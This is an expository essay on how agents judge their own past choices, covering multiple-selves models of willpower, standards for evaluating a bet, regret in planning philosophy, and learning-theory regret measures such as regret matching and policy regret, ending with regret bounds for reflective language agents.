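Suppose each day's self can do something worth 0, 1 or 2, and each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before. Every self does the action worth 1 as long as all the earlier selves did, but if any self does anything else, every later self does the action worth 0. Keeping to the pattern is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while a self that does the action worth 2 gets 2 today and nothing afterwards. So every self keeps to the pattern, and its beliefs about its successors are correct, even though they would earn 20 if they all did the action worth 2. The essay describes such an agent as paranoid, keeping to a strict regimen to be sure of getting any reward at all.

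If one self breaks the pattern anyway, the next self expects its successors to earn 0 whatever it does, so it would do better to take 2 today than 0. Game theorists would therefore say that the threat of punishment is not credible. The pattern fails a stricter condition they often use, *subgame perfection*, which requires each player's strategy to be the best response in every situation that could arise, including those that never do.

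*Identities as Schelling Fences* accepts the objection but argues that the stricter condition goes too far, because people sometimes carry out punishments that no longer serve any purpose. That is true, but it is less obvious why a self would forever punish another self whose interests it fully shares. The essay's informal example is more plausible. Dean thinks of himself as hard-working, and he stays up late working because he doubts he would work hard tomorrow even if he went to bed early. The next day he is tired, which presumably gives him more reason to doubt himself.

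Game theorists usually explain how rational players coordinate by assuming *common knowledge of rationality*, meaning that all the players are rational, they all know this, they all know that they know it, and so on. The essay proposes that an agent's selves can use a shared identity instead. A recovering alcoholic doesn't usually calculate how one drink would affect her forecasts of later drinking. She abstains because she sees herself as someone who doesn't drink, and she expects her later selves to see themselves the same way. Her identity works as a *Schelling fence*, a line so obvious that her selves can hold to it without negotiating. She also doesn't have to work out what each self believes about the others.

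This is a conjecture, and the essay only sketches what a theorem might look like. The simplest case would be an agent that identifies with a fixed routine. The conjecture is persuasive as a description of people, but identity can preserve a bad pattern as easily as a good one. Dean's late nights, for example, are part of his identity. An identity may explain why successive selves keep to one of several self-sustaining patterns, but the agent still needs a way to tell whether that pattern is the right one.

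### The selves as a team

Gold, in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, proposes that a self can ask what the person as a whole should do over time, and then do its part, instead of asking "What should I do now?" Gold adapts this from *team reasoning*, a theory of how members of a group cooperate by asking "What should we do?"

Her example is Jo, who can study or rest on each of two days before an exam. Each day of study makes that day 3 worse for her and the day of the exam 5 better. Each of her selves cares about the whole period but gives double weight to its own day. The table shows how the first two selves value each outcome, with the first day's self listed first.

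| | Studies on day 2 | Rests on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies on day 1 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Rests on day 1 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each self does better by resting, whatever the other does, so both rest and each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would each get if both studied. If each self instead asks what Jo should do over the whole period, it adds up the experiences without the double weight. Both selves then study, because two days of study are worth 10 − 6 = 4, one is worth 5 − 3 = 2, and none is worth 0.

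Gold notices that this is too easy. A self that aimed at Jo's overall good would study even if it were sure the other self would rest, without needing to think of itself as part of a team. So Gold changes the exam to one that Jo passes only if she studies on both days. Two days of study are still worth 4, but one day alone is worth −3. If the first self thinks there is a probability *p* that the second will also reason as part of the team, and that it will otherwise rest, studying has an expected value of 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*). This is positive when *p* is more than 3/7. As with the professor, whether it makes sense to begin depends on a forecast about a later self. Gold thinks many problems of self-control have this structure, because people want a result they can notice, such as fitting into a dress, and skipping one dessert doesn't produce one.

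The 3/7 figure depends on how selfish the second self is. If it still gives its own day only double weight, then once the first self has studied, studying too is worth −3 − 6 + 10 = 1 to the second self and resting is worth −3, so it will study without any team reasoning. Gold's calculation assumes that the second self cares only about its own experiences unless it identifies with the whole person, and few people are that indifferent to tomorrow.

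Gold's proposal is more useful for explaining resolutions. If Jo's first self resolves to study on both days, an entirely self-interested second self has no reason to respect the resolution, since it was designed to override what that self now wants. A second self that identifies with Jo as a whole shares the first self's aim and can follow the plan. Gold does not fully explain how this identification comes about, but she cites experiments in which people became more patient when researchers led them to feel more connected to their later selves.

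### A reason or a circle

White defends the use of self-prediction but begins with a case where it goes wrong. A friend comes into some money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only predicting and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His prediction may be accurate, but he is treating a decision he could make as something he can only wait to find out.

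The dieter who resists because tonight's choice is evidence about later evenings may be doing the same, depending on why she expects more successes after resisting than after eating. Suppose she is equally likely to be a firm dieter, who resists on eight evenings in ten, or a weak one, who resists on two. If she resists tonight, her credence that she is firm rises to 0.8, and she can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 successes over the next ten evenings. If she eats, she can expect only 3.2. The difference of 3.6 is far more than the 1/2 she needed. But if nothing she does tonight affects which kind of dieter she is or how she will behave later, resisting is only good news about herself and won't cause any extra successes. Under Gaifman's acyclicity principle, she should then leave the difference out of her decision, though someone who takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem might disagree.

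If she will remember tonight and try harder tomorrow because of it, however, the later successes are effects of resisting, and she can count them under Gaifman's exception for signalling. To tell the cases apart, she can imagine that she will have forgotten tonight's choice by morning. If she would still expect more successes after resisting than after eating, her choice is probably only a sign of what she is like, unless it helps build a habit, which can happen without memory. If she wouldn't, her choice matters because her later selves will know about it. The professor's reason for protecting his reputation passes this test.

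The reasoning of Ainslie's dieter is more doubtful. She guesses that she will resist, then treats that guess as giving her more to lose if she gives in. This may be how people talk themselves into things, but it is circular as a reason to resist, because the guess is about the choice she is making. She doesn't need the guess, since she can compare what she expects after resisting with what she expects after giving in.

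Pessimistic forecasts can serve as excuses, as Pierre's did. White also imagines someone with high cholesterol who expects to abandon a new diet soon and therefore eats an extra-cheese pizza at lunch. If he is like Ainslie's dieter, eating the pizza helps make his forecast true, and he should count that as a reason not to eat it.

Temptation usually lasts longer than a moment, so the dieter can make better use of her doubts by applying them to a later choice. At eight o'clock, she can use her record to predict whether she will still be holding out at nine. If the record is bad, she has a good reason to ask for the bill before the waiter brings the dessert menu.

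## By what standard a past choice is judged

A record of past choices can show what someone is likely to do next, but not whether they chose well. A dieter who keeps to her diet on eight evenings in ten may still have been wrong to refuse the cake at her sister's wedding. To judge a past choice, people have to decide whose beliefs and values to use. This applies even to their own choices, because their beliefs and values may have changed since.

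Suppose Ruth is expecting a parcel and bets her colleague Omar that it will arrive by Friday. If it does, Omar will lend her his mountain cabin for a weekend, which is worth 100 to her. If it doesn't, she will pay him 200. She thinks her chance of winning is 0.9, so the bet has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, and she accepts. The parcel arrives on Monday. Ruth then looks up the courier's records and finds that only half of its parcels arrive on time. With a chance of 0.5, the bet's expected value was 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50. A year later she has taken up climbing, and a weekend at the cabin would be worth 300 to her.

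| Standard | Chance of winning | Value of the weekend | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and values held then | 0.5 not yet known; believed 0.9 | 100 | 70 |
| Present beliefs, past values | 0.5 | 100 | −50 |
| Present beliefs and values | 0.5 | 300 | 50 |

### Blame and correction

Whether Ruth deserves blame depends on the first standard. The bet was worth 70 by her own beliefs and values, so she did what she was committed to doing by accepting it. If she had put the chance at 0.6 and accepted anyway, the bet would have been worth −20 by her own beliefs and values, and she could blame herself for accepting it even if she had won.

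The same standard applies to her earlier choice not to check the odds, so it does not excuse every careless belief. Suppose her credence of 0.9 came from thinking it 8/9 likely that the courier was good and delivered 95% of its parcels on time, and 1/9 likely that it was bad and delivered only half on time. Checking the records would have saved her from a bet worth −50 if the courier was bad, and changed nothing if it was good, so checking was worth 50/9, or about 5.6, to her. If the search would have taken only a minute, she should have done it, even by the beliefs she had then. Skipping it was a mistake, but accepting the bet was still the right choice once she had skipped it.

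The second standard supports a correction. Parfit (2001) distinguishes the reasons that motivate people from the reasons that facts give them. If a man jumps into a canal because of a false belief, the belief motivates him but he has no good reason to jump. If he hasn't noticed that the canal is frozen, he has a reason not to jump that can't motivate him. Similarly, the courier's record gave Ruth a reason to refuse the bet, but she didn't know the record. She should now lower her estimate for this courier, and perhaps for others she has judged on equally little evidence. If she uses her old values, the whole difference between 70 and −50 comes from the odds, which helps her see how much the mistake mattered.

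Under the third standard, she should accept if Omar offers the same bet again, because she now values the weekend much more. This doesn't justify her original choice, since she had no idea then that she would take up climbing.

A useful correction has to rely on things Ruth could find out before making a similar bet, such as the courier's record. "Present beliefs" therefore can't mean everything she now knows. She knows that the parcel came late, and given that fact the bet was certain to cost her 200. If she judged bets by everything she knew afterward, every lost bet would be a mistake.

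For the same reason, a bad outcome alone supports neither blame nor a change in how she bets. A bet with a 0.9 chance of winning loses one time in ten, and losing it doesn't change what she believed when she made it. Even if she never saw the records, the loss would be evidence about the courier, because a late parcel is ten times as likely from the bad courier as from the good one. Her credence that the courier is bad would rise from 1/9 to 5/9, and her credence that she would win another such bet would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. That bet would still be worth 10, so she should accept it. After a second loss, the next bet would be worth −40, and she should stop.

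### "I'll be glad I did it"

Sometimes a choice changes the values by which the agent will later judge it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning. A fourteen-year-old girl thinking about having a baby could reason the same way, since she knows that she would love the child and be glad she had it, but this seems a poor reason to have a baby at fourteen.

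Some failures of this reasoning are easy to explain because the later gladness is unreasonable or misinformed. A drug might make someone happy with terrible decisions, or an explorer might be glad of an expedition only because misleading evidence convinced her that she had made a discovery. Harman sets such cases aside because a mother who is glad that her child exists is neither unreasonable nor misinformed.

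Another objection is that the girl would be glad either way. If she waited, she would love the child she had later, so the same reasoning would support both conceiving now and waiting. This shows that the reasoning is flawed, but Harman doesn't think it explains why. People who expect to be glad whichever way they choose usually conclude that either choice is reasonable, but it isn't reasonable for the girl to have a baby at fourteen.

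Harman's explanation is that what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love. The mother may agree that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that this child exists. Before she conceives, she has no child to love, so she lacks this reason for the preference. Later gladness is a good guide only when it indicates that the choice would be best, as it did with the paper. The mother can therefore be glad of what she did at fourteen and also judge that she chose badly.

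Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks this kind of reasoning is mistaken even for deciding how to spend an evening, because it ignores what the agent values now and compares the wrong things later. He proposes treating a person as a group made up of their selves at different times. The agent then evaluates an option by taking a weighted average of the values that its past, present and future selves would give to the option's result.

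In one of his examples, a reader must choose between a romance and a thriller. She now values reading the romance at 6 and the thriller at 2. Whichever she reads will absorb her, so afterwards she will value having read it at 8 and having read the other at 1. If her present and future selves have equal weight, the romance is worth (6 + 8)/2 = 7 and the thriller (2 + 8)/2 = 5. She should read the romance, although she would be glad to have read the thriller if she chose that. The calculation leaves out the 1 because it is the value she would give to a book she hadn't read.

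This means an agent should sometimes choose an option even though it will later wish for a different result. Pettigrew imagines a diner with two set menus. One begins with a pill that will make her love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The other begins with a pill that will make her hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and ends with the ice cream. The first menu is obviously better, though it will leave her wishing for ice cream. Pettigrew points out that she can wish for a different result without thinking she should have chosen differently.

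Pettigrew also thinks an agent may give weight to values it has abandoned. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, then lost interest and wanted to study physics. On the same day, she receives a place at university and an invitation to join a band. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, who is undecided about university. Roshni takes into account the wishes of her late grandmother, who made sacrifices for her education and wanted her to go. Blandine's earlier selves also made sacrifices that benefit her now, so she may give their wishes some weight.

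An obvious difference is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that if a person is a group of selves, Blandine's earlier selves also kept their values for as long as they existed. This reply is convincing only if her change of values just happened to her. If she thought hard about music and found good reasons to give it up, she has already considered what her earlier selves wanted.

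Pettigrew's weights also depend on how much the selves disagree. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew says Fernando can give his retired self less weight because its values are so far from his present ones, and that he should sign. That may be right for Fernando, but this rule is dangerous for an agent that wants to check its own choices, because the selves most likely to criticise a choice would have the least influence.

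Averaging also requires a value of 8 to mean the same for one self as for another. This is like comparing how much two people value something. Even if an agent can make this comparison, the average helps it make the original choice and does not replace the first standard. If Ruth had foreseen her interest in climbing, she could have valued the weekend at more than 100 when she accepted the bet. She didn't foresee it, so her new interest is irrelevant to whether she chose well.

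### Wanting what one expects to want

Pettigrew lets present and future values disagree and looks for a compromise. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) regards a disagreement that the person can foresee as a sign of irrationality. His principle of *Desire Reflection* applies van Fraassen's Reflection Principle to desires instead of credences. It says that how much a person now desires something should equal the weighted average of how much they might desire it later. Formally, Des₁(*X*) = E₁(Des₂(*X*)), where Des₁ and Des₂ measure how desirable *X* is to the person at the earlier and later times, and E₁ is the average weighted by the person's probabilities at the earlier time.

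The principle allows someone to prefer bananas today and know that their taste will change to oranges tomorrow. But it forbids wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning they will want an orange for the same lunch. Arntzenius imagines a customer with a standing order for orange juice. Today she would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead two days from now, but she knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to switch back. If she makes both changes, she gets the juice she would have had anyway and loses 20 cents. A sophisticated chooser would avoid this loss by not switching today. Arntzenius acknowledges this reply but still finds such foreseeable reversals worrying.

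This is too strong as a general principle, and Harman rejects a similar one because of cases like the young mother's. But Arntzenius needs only the weaker principle that merely learning new evidence should not produce a foreseeable reversal. Suppose someone has a friend with the same values and initial beliefs, who has since learned more. If the friend can't pass on the information but can give advice, it makes sense to take the advice. A later self that differs only in having more information is in the same position as the friend.

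Ruth satisfies the weaker principle. Before she bet, she thought it 8/9 likely that the records would show a good courier and make the bet worth 85, and 1/9 likely that they would make it worth −50. The average is 70, which is what the bet was worth to her then. She knew she might later judge the bet a mistake, but she couldn't foresee that she would. The young mother doesn't violate the principle either, because she changed her preference by coming to love her child, not just by learning something.

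The weaker principle is more controversial in Newcomb's problem. In Arntzenius's version, the open box contains $1, and the closed box contains $10 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected Mary to take only that box. Under evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what they are evidence for, the closed box alone is worth 0.9 × 10 = $9 and both boxes are worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = $2. But suppose Mary takes only the closed box and then sees what is in both. Whatever she sees, she will think that taking both would have earned her $1 more. She can foresee this judgement, so evidential decision theory violates the principle, while causal decision theory satisfies it. Someone who takes only the closed box, as Gaifman recommends, may accept a foreseeable regret for the higher average winnings.

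### Regret at the end of a plan

Foreseeable regret is also the basis of Bratman's advice that planners should consider how they will see things when a plan is over. Regret here means an attitude towards what one did, not the quantity that learning theorists call regret. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) describes a diner whose policy is to drink only one glass of wine so that she can work after dinner. When a second glass is in front of her, she briefly values it more than keeping to the policy. Normally she should act on what she values at the time, since keeping to a policy merely because she adopted it would be "policy worship". But she knows that she would later regret drinking the second glass and be glad if she refused it. Planners usually identify with how they will see things later, so this knowledge can justify keeping to the policy.

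Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, states the resulting *no-regret condition* more exactly. To form an intention, an agent must expect that, once the plan is over, it will not regret having carried it out and would regret not having done so. The diner's policy meets this condition, unlike a plan to drink Kavka's toxin.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, adds that a person who carries out such a plan acts "together" with their earlier and later selves, much as people do when they share a plan. He suggests that planners want to govern their own lives over time, and that this gives the diner a reason to keep to her policy when she is tempted. Millgram, reviewing Bratman's book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, doubts that many people want to govern their lives over time very much. He notes that people readily take jobs in which employers control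 their time, and enjoy stories about being swept away by passion.

Hinchman objects that an agent may have good reason to ignore a regret it expects. Suppose a woman is about to join a cult that she knows will make her hate her parents. She plans to spend a last week showing them that she loves them. She expects to regret that week for the rest of her life, but she can still plan it, and the expected regret doesn't seem to be a reason against it.

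He therefore replaces the self that the agent expects to become with one that it *projects*, an imagined later self that still makes sense of things as the agent does now. He also narrows what this self must not regret. Plans can turn out badly in ways nobody could foresee, so this self may regret the result, but it must not feel *trust-regret*, which is regret at having relied on one's own earlier intention.

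Hinchman thinks trust-regret has to be fair, so it would be wrong to feel it about an earlier self who could not have foreseen what made the trust look foolish. He contrasts fair regret with the bitterness of parents who condemn nearly everything they did when young, including things that made perfect sense at the time. This fits the first standard for Ruth's bet. She may be sorry that she lost, but she should not regret relying on her own judgement unless she could easily have checked the records.

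However, a projected self can't serve as a judge of the plan, because the planner can project one who approves of it. Hinchman's own example is an addict who has resolved to give up drugs but also plans to buy some more. When he makes the second plan, he projects a later self who won't regret buying drugs "just one more time". Hinchman accepts this because he wants to explain how an intention can be stable, and even a bad one can be. Projecting a later self who has no regrets therefore doesn't show that the addict chose well.

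### Is rationality only about the present?

Bratman and Hinchman think that an agent's relation to its own earlier and later selves has a special role in rational planning. Hedden disagrees, arguing in *Time-slice rationality* that, for judging rationality, the relation between a person at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, a critical discussion of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons*, divides the view into two claims. The first, *Synchronicity*, is that every requirement of rationality concerns how an agent is at a single time. The second, *Impartiality*, is that in working out what attitudes to have, an agent should use its beliefs about its attitudes at other times just as it uses its beliefs about other people's attitudes.

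One argument for the view is that rational requirements should depend on the agent's own perspective. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) names Sarah Moss among the philosophers who discuss this argument and compares two rules. The rule "Follow through on the plans you made yesterday" is useless to someone who has forgotten those plans. "Follow through on the plans you now believe you made yesterday" can guide that person, but it depends only on what they believe now.

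Podgorski objects that reasoning takes time, so there must be requirements on how it unfolds. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden allows that there may be such requirements but says they would derive from more basic requirements about single moments. Neither claim prevents people from judging past choices. On Hedden's view, Ruth's bet was rational if it fitted her beliefs and values when she made it, and the same test applies to Omar's side.

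Defenders of the view still have to explain why some sequences of choices look irrational. Suppose someone pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple, then another nickel to trade back. Each trade may have made sense at the time, but the pair looks foolish. Doody uses two imaginary game shows to try to explain why, without appealing to any requirements that apply across time.

In one game, the contestant knows that one box contains a beach holiday and another a skiing holiday. She can add a $50 voucher to either box before choosing which to take. She prefers the beach and thinks she will probably still prefer it when she chooses, so she puts the voucher in that box. Then she changes her mind, takes the skiing holiday and loses the voucher. In the other game, the contestant's favourite holiday has a 5/6 chance of being in the box where she puts the voucher. It is in the other box, so she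 takes that one and also loses $50. Both contestants chose sensibly at each step, but the first seems irrational and the second only unlucky.

Doody's explanation is that the first contestant could have hidden her failure by taking the beach holiday and the voucher, which would have made her look like someone with stable preferences. The second contestant would have revealed a lost bet whichever box she took, because the audience knew the odds. People need others to see them as good partners, so they have come to want a flattering but plausible story about themselves. If the first contestant wanted such a story too, she had a reason *at that moment* to take the beach holiday, and she may have been irrational to ignore it.

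Doody admits that the evolutionary background of his explanation is speculative. Even if people want such stories, there could still be real requirements across time. His account is more useful as a warning that people who want to have been consistent and sensible are biased judges of their own past. For example, Ruth might misremember her credence as 0.7, or tell herself that she bet only to please Omar.

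### Judging oneself and judging others

If Omar's sister had made the same bet with the same beliefs and values, all three standards would give the same results for her as for Ruth. Ruth may remember more about her own reasons, though wanting a flattering story may distort her memory. She also has to pay the 200, and she can revise her own estimates but can only advise someone else to revise theirs. These differences affect her evidence and what she can do with a judgement, but not what makes the judgement correct.

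Plans are a harder case, because someone who drops a plan for no reason seems to let down their earlier self in particular. But people who share a plan can let each other down in the same way, which is the comparison Bratman uses. Hinchman illustrates trust-regret with a woman who lets a co-worker take her on a tour of the premises and realises too late that it was part of a scheme. She can ask whether it was reasonable, given what she knew, to trust the co-worker, and she can ask the same about trusting an intention of her own. Unlike a co-worker, an earlier self can't respond if she backs out, but this difference doesn't change the standard for judging whether the trust was reasonable.

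Judging an earlier self is therefore the same kind of task as judging another person. This conclusion requires something like Hedden's impartiality, but not his claim that all rational requirements concern a single time. A person may well be required not to drop plans for no reason, as long as the same requirement applies to two people who have agreed to paint a fence together.

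## Turning judgements of past choices into a new policy

After losing her bet, Ruth could correct her estimate of the courier. An agent that faces the same choice many times can also turn its record directly into a new policy, without working out which of its beliefs were wrong. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how to improve with experience, has simple methods for this, some with guarantees that hold however the world behaves.

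### Regret as a number

Suppose Nadia sells ice cream from a van. Each day she goes to either the park or the beach, and in the evening other traders tell her what she would have earned at the other place. The table shows the amounts for her first three days, in hundreds of dollars.

| Day | Park would pay | Beach would pay | Nadia chose | She earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Park | 1 |
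| 2 | 0 | 2 | Park | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | Beach | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | | 2 |

If she had gone to the park every day, she would have earned 5, which is 3 more than she did. Going to the beach every day would have earned her 6, or 4 more. Learning theorists call these differences her *external regret* for the park and the beach. External regret is negative if she did better than the fixed alternative.

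*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) proposed a family of methods called *regret matching*. In the simplest one, the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to its regret, and gives no probability to options whose regret is zero or negative. Nadia's regret is 3 for the park and 4 for the beach, so on day 4 she goes to the park with probability 3/7 and to the beach with probability 4/7. If neither place had positive regret, she could choose however she liked.

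Suppose she goes to the beach on day 4 and earns 3, when the park would have earned her 2. She has now earned 5, compared with 7 for always choosing the park and 9 for always choosing the beach. Her regrets are 2 for the park and 4 for the beach, so on day 5 she goes to the beach with probability 2/3.

These figures rely on hindsight, but regret matching only compares Nadia with someone who picked one place and went there every day, which takes no daily foresight. With perfect hindsight, she would have gone to the beach twice and then to the park, for a total of 9, but no method can promise to match that. If a coin toss decided each day which place was worth 1 and which was worth 0, someone with perfect hindsight would get 1 a day, and any method that had to choose before the toss would average 1/2. Luck can still dominate the comparison with a single place over three days, but it matters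 less as the days add up.

### Why average regret disappears

The guarantee depends on how the probabilities balance the regrets. On day 4, suppose the park pays *a* and the beach pays *b*. Nadia expects to earn (3*a* + 4*b*)/7. On average, her regret for the park therefore changes by *a* − (3*a* + 4*b*)/7 = 4(*a* − *b*)/7, and her regret for the beach changes by −3(*a* − *b*)/7. If we multiply each change by the regret she already has and add the results, we get

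3 × 4(*a* − *b*)/7 − 4 × 3(*a* − *b*)/7 = 0.

This holds for any *a* and *b*. If we draw her two regrets as an arrow on a graph, the average daily change is at right angles to the arrow. By Pythagoras's theorem, the arrow's squared length grows on average by no more than the square of one day's change. If every payoff is between 0 and 4, that is at most 16 a day, because her regret for the place she chose stays the same and her regret for the other changes by at most 4. After *T* days the arrow's expected length is at most 4√*T*, so her average regret per day should be at most 4/√*T*. This is 0.4 after 100 days and 0.04 after 10,000.

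Hart and Mas-Colell show that, with probability 1, the agent's average earnings end up no worse than those of any fixed option, whatever anyone else does. They derive this general result from a 1956 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. James Hannan had shown in 1957 that some procedure guarantees such earnings.

The guarantee requires a fixed, finite list of options and limits on each day's payoff. It also requires that nobody who influences the payoffs can foresee the agent's random draw. If a rival could always predict where Nadia would go, and made that place pay 0 and the other pay 1, she would have nothing after 100 days. With those same payoffs, going to one of the two places every day would have earned her at least 50.

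Nadia also has to learn what she would have earned at the place she didn't choose. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* removes this requirement by modifying the method for agents that see only their own earnings. With the modified method, Nadia uses her earnings on beach days to estimate what she would have earned there on the days she chose the park. If she chose the beach on a day when the park was three times as likely, she counts that day's earnings three times, because on average there are three park days with the same odds for each such beach day. The drawback is that she must keep trying every option occasionally.

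Finally, the guarantee is about averages over the past. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) describes regret matching as the update rule inside a standard method for games with hidden information, such as poker. The usual guarantees apply to the average of all the strategies played so far, and in some small games the current strategy of a popular variant never settles. The paper proves that the current strategy of another variant does settle in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. An agent's latest policy may therefore not be good even if its average record is excellent, unless its method has this stronger property.

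### Mistakes that depend on what one chose

External regret can miss a mistake that an agent makes only on some occasions. Suppose Nadia can also park at the station, and over 20 days she makes ten trips to the park and ten to the beach.

| | Park pays | Beach pays | Station pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day she chose the park | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Each day she chose the beach | 0 | 2 | 0 |

She earns 40. She would have earned 20 by always choosing the park or always choosing the beach, and 30 by always choosing the station, so she has no positive external regret. But she would have earned 50 if she had gone to the station each time she chose the park. The difference of 10 is her *internal regret* for choosing the park instead of the station. With only two options, internal and external regret are the same, since replacing every park day with a beach day means always going to the beach.

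Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure uses internal regret. Nadia starts from the place she chose last, say the park. Her average regret for not having gone to the station on her park days is 10/20, or 0.5 a day. She divides this by a fixed number large enough to keep switching unlikely, such as 20, and goes to the station with the resulting probability, 1/40. Otherwise she goes to the park again.

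The chance of staying put is essential. Suppose two friends want to meet but go to different cafés. If both always switched after a failure, they would swap cafés and miss each other every day. If each sometimes stays, sooner or later only one will switch, and they will meet.

Internal regret also connects an agent's criticism of itself with how a group behaves. Suppose Nadia has a rival with his own van. A van alone at the beach earns 4, a van alone at the park earns 2, and if both go to the same place they earn 1 each. A referee could toss a coin each morning to send one van to the beach and the other to the park. A driver who disobeyed would earn 1 instead of the 4 at the beach or 2 at the park, so this arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium*. Each driver earns 3 on average. If they randomised independently instead, the equilibrium would be for each to go to the beach with probability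 3/4, and each would earn only 1.75 on average.

Nadia and her rival don't need a real referee. If their record shows Nadia at the beach and her rival at the park half the time, and the reverse the other half, neither has any internal regret. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that the record of all players' choices approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if every player's average internal regret approaches zero. If all players follow Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, their record will therefore approach this set even if they don't know each other's payoffs, although it may keep moving instead of settling on one equilibrium.

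If only one player follows the procedure, an opponent who knows it can keep that player's regrets positive. A more complicated version, in which the player solves a set of equations every round, drives internal regret to zero whatever the others do. Its average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that no faster rate is possible in general.

### When the past would have gone differently

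Internal and external regret both hold the rest of the past fixed. They compare the beach with the park on day 3, given everything that had happened by then. This is reasonable if Nadia's earlier choices had no effect on day 3, but otherwise it can be badly misleading.

Suppose Nadia and her rival each set a high or a low price every day. They earn 3 each if both prices are high and 1 each if both are low. If the prices differ, the seller with the low price earns 5 and the other earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The rival starts with a high price and then copies Nadia's price from the day before. The table shows what happens over 100 days.

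| Nadia's price | She earns | Ordinary regret for the other price | What the other price would really have earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 5 + 99 = 104 | 3 − 104 = −101 | 300 |
| Always high | 300 | 500 − 300 = 200 | 104 |

If she always charges the low price, ordinary regret gives her no reason to change, because a high price would have earned almost nothing against the low prices her rival charged. If she always charges the high price, ordinary regret gives her a strong reason to lower it, but doing so would cost her about 2 a day.

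*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) explains that ordinary regret imagines the agent making different choices while the world still reacts to its real ones. An algorithm could even score well by provoking conditions in which every option does badly, "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". The paper proposes *policy regret*, which compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned by following another policy from the start, including all the reactions to that policy. By this measure, Nadia has a regret of 300 − 104 = 196 if she always charges the low price and none if she always charges the high price.

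*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an agent without policy regret must also be without external regret. Nadia's example shows that it need not be, since the high price is the better of her two fixed policies, yet her external regret for the low price grows by 2 every day. A similar problem arises for an agent whose later selves react to what it does now. The dieter who will abandon her diet after one lapse cannot judge that lapse by assuming her later evenings would have been the same without it.

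Policy regret is a better measure, but it is harder to reduce. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep it low in every environment. Their proof uses an environment with one bad action that the learner has some chance of taking first. If the learner starts with that action, it has a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise, it has no loss in later rounds. A learner that starts with the bad action has no ordinary regret, because no single later choice would have helped, but its policy regret grows every round. It can't learn to avoid this outcome because it makes only one first move.

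Learning becomes possible if the effects of a choice wear off. Nadia's rival remembers only one day, so she could keep each price for ten days and treat that period as a single trial. Ten days of high prices after a low-price trial earn 0 + 9 × 3 = 27, or 2.7 a day. Ten days of low prices after a high-price trial earn 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, or 1.4 a day. Only the first day of each trial reflects the previous price, so she can see that the high price is better.

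Arora and colleagues show that this *mini-batch* method works with any learner whose ordinary regret is low, if the environment's memory is limited. The agent learns more slowly because it gets fewer trials. For a typical learner choosing from a fixed list, total regret grows roughly as *T*^(2/3) instead of √*T*. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. But the agent doesn't have to imagine how the world would have reacted to a different policy, because it tries the policy for long enough to find out.

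### An agent that writes its own programs

Unlike Nadia, some artificial agents add to their list of options. A *reflective language agent* uses a language model whose parameters stay fixed, and improves by saving lessons or programs for later tasks. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) proves bounds on the policy regret of such agents. It compares the agent with other complete procedures, each working from its own history and within the same budget, so a rival procedure can't use a program that only the agent has written.

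In their simplest example, each task gives the agent a 0 or a 1, and the agent must return the same number. The agent starts with a program that adds 1, so it always fails. After each of the first *k* tasks, it *generates* a new program, which has a 1/2 chance of being correct. It *validates* the program by testing both possible inputs, and saves it if it passes. If the agent has found a correct program after *k* attempts, it *executes* that program on the remaining *k*² tasks. The first of these *k*² tasks includes a check that spoils a correct answer with probability 1/4.

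Each attempt uses two units, one to generate the program and one to validate it, whether or not it succeeds. Saving the correct program and running the check take one unit each, so the agent needs a budget of 2*k* + 2. With *k* = 10, there are 110 tasks and the budget is 22. The agent fails the first 10 tasks and has a 1/1,024 chance of never finding the correct program, so its expected number of failures is about 10.3. The best rival uses a more specific prompt before the first task and never fails, so the agent's regret is also about 10.3, compared with 110 without reflection.

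In this example, the general theory gives an upper limit of (3 + ln 2)*k* + 1/4 failures, or about 37 when *k* is 10. This limit is much higher than the actual number of failures, but it grows more slowly than the number of tasks. When *k* is 100, the limit is about 370 failures in 10,100 tasks.

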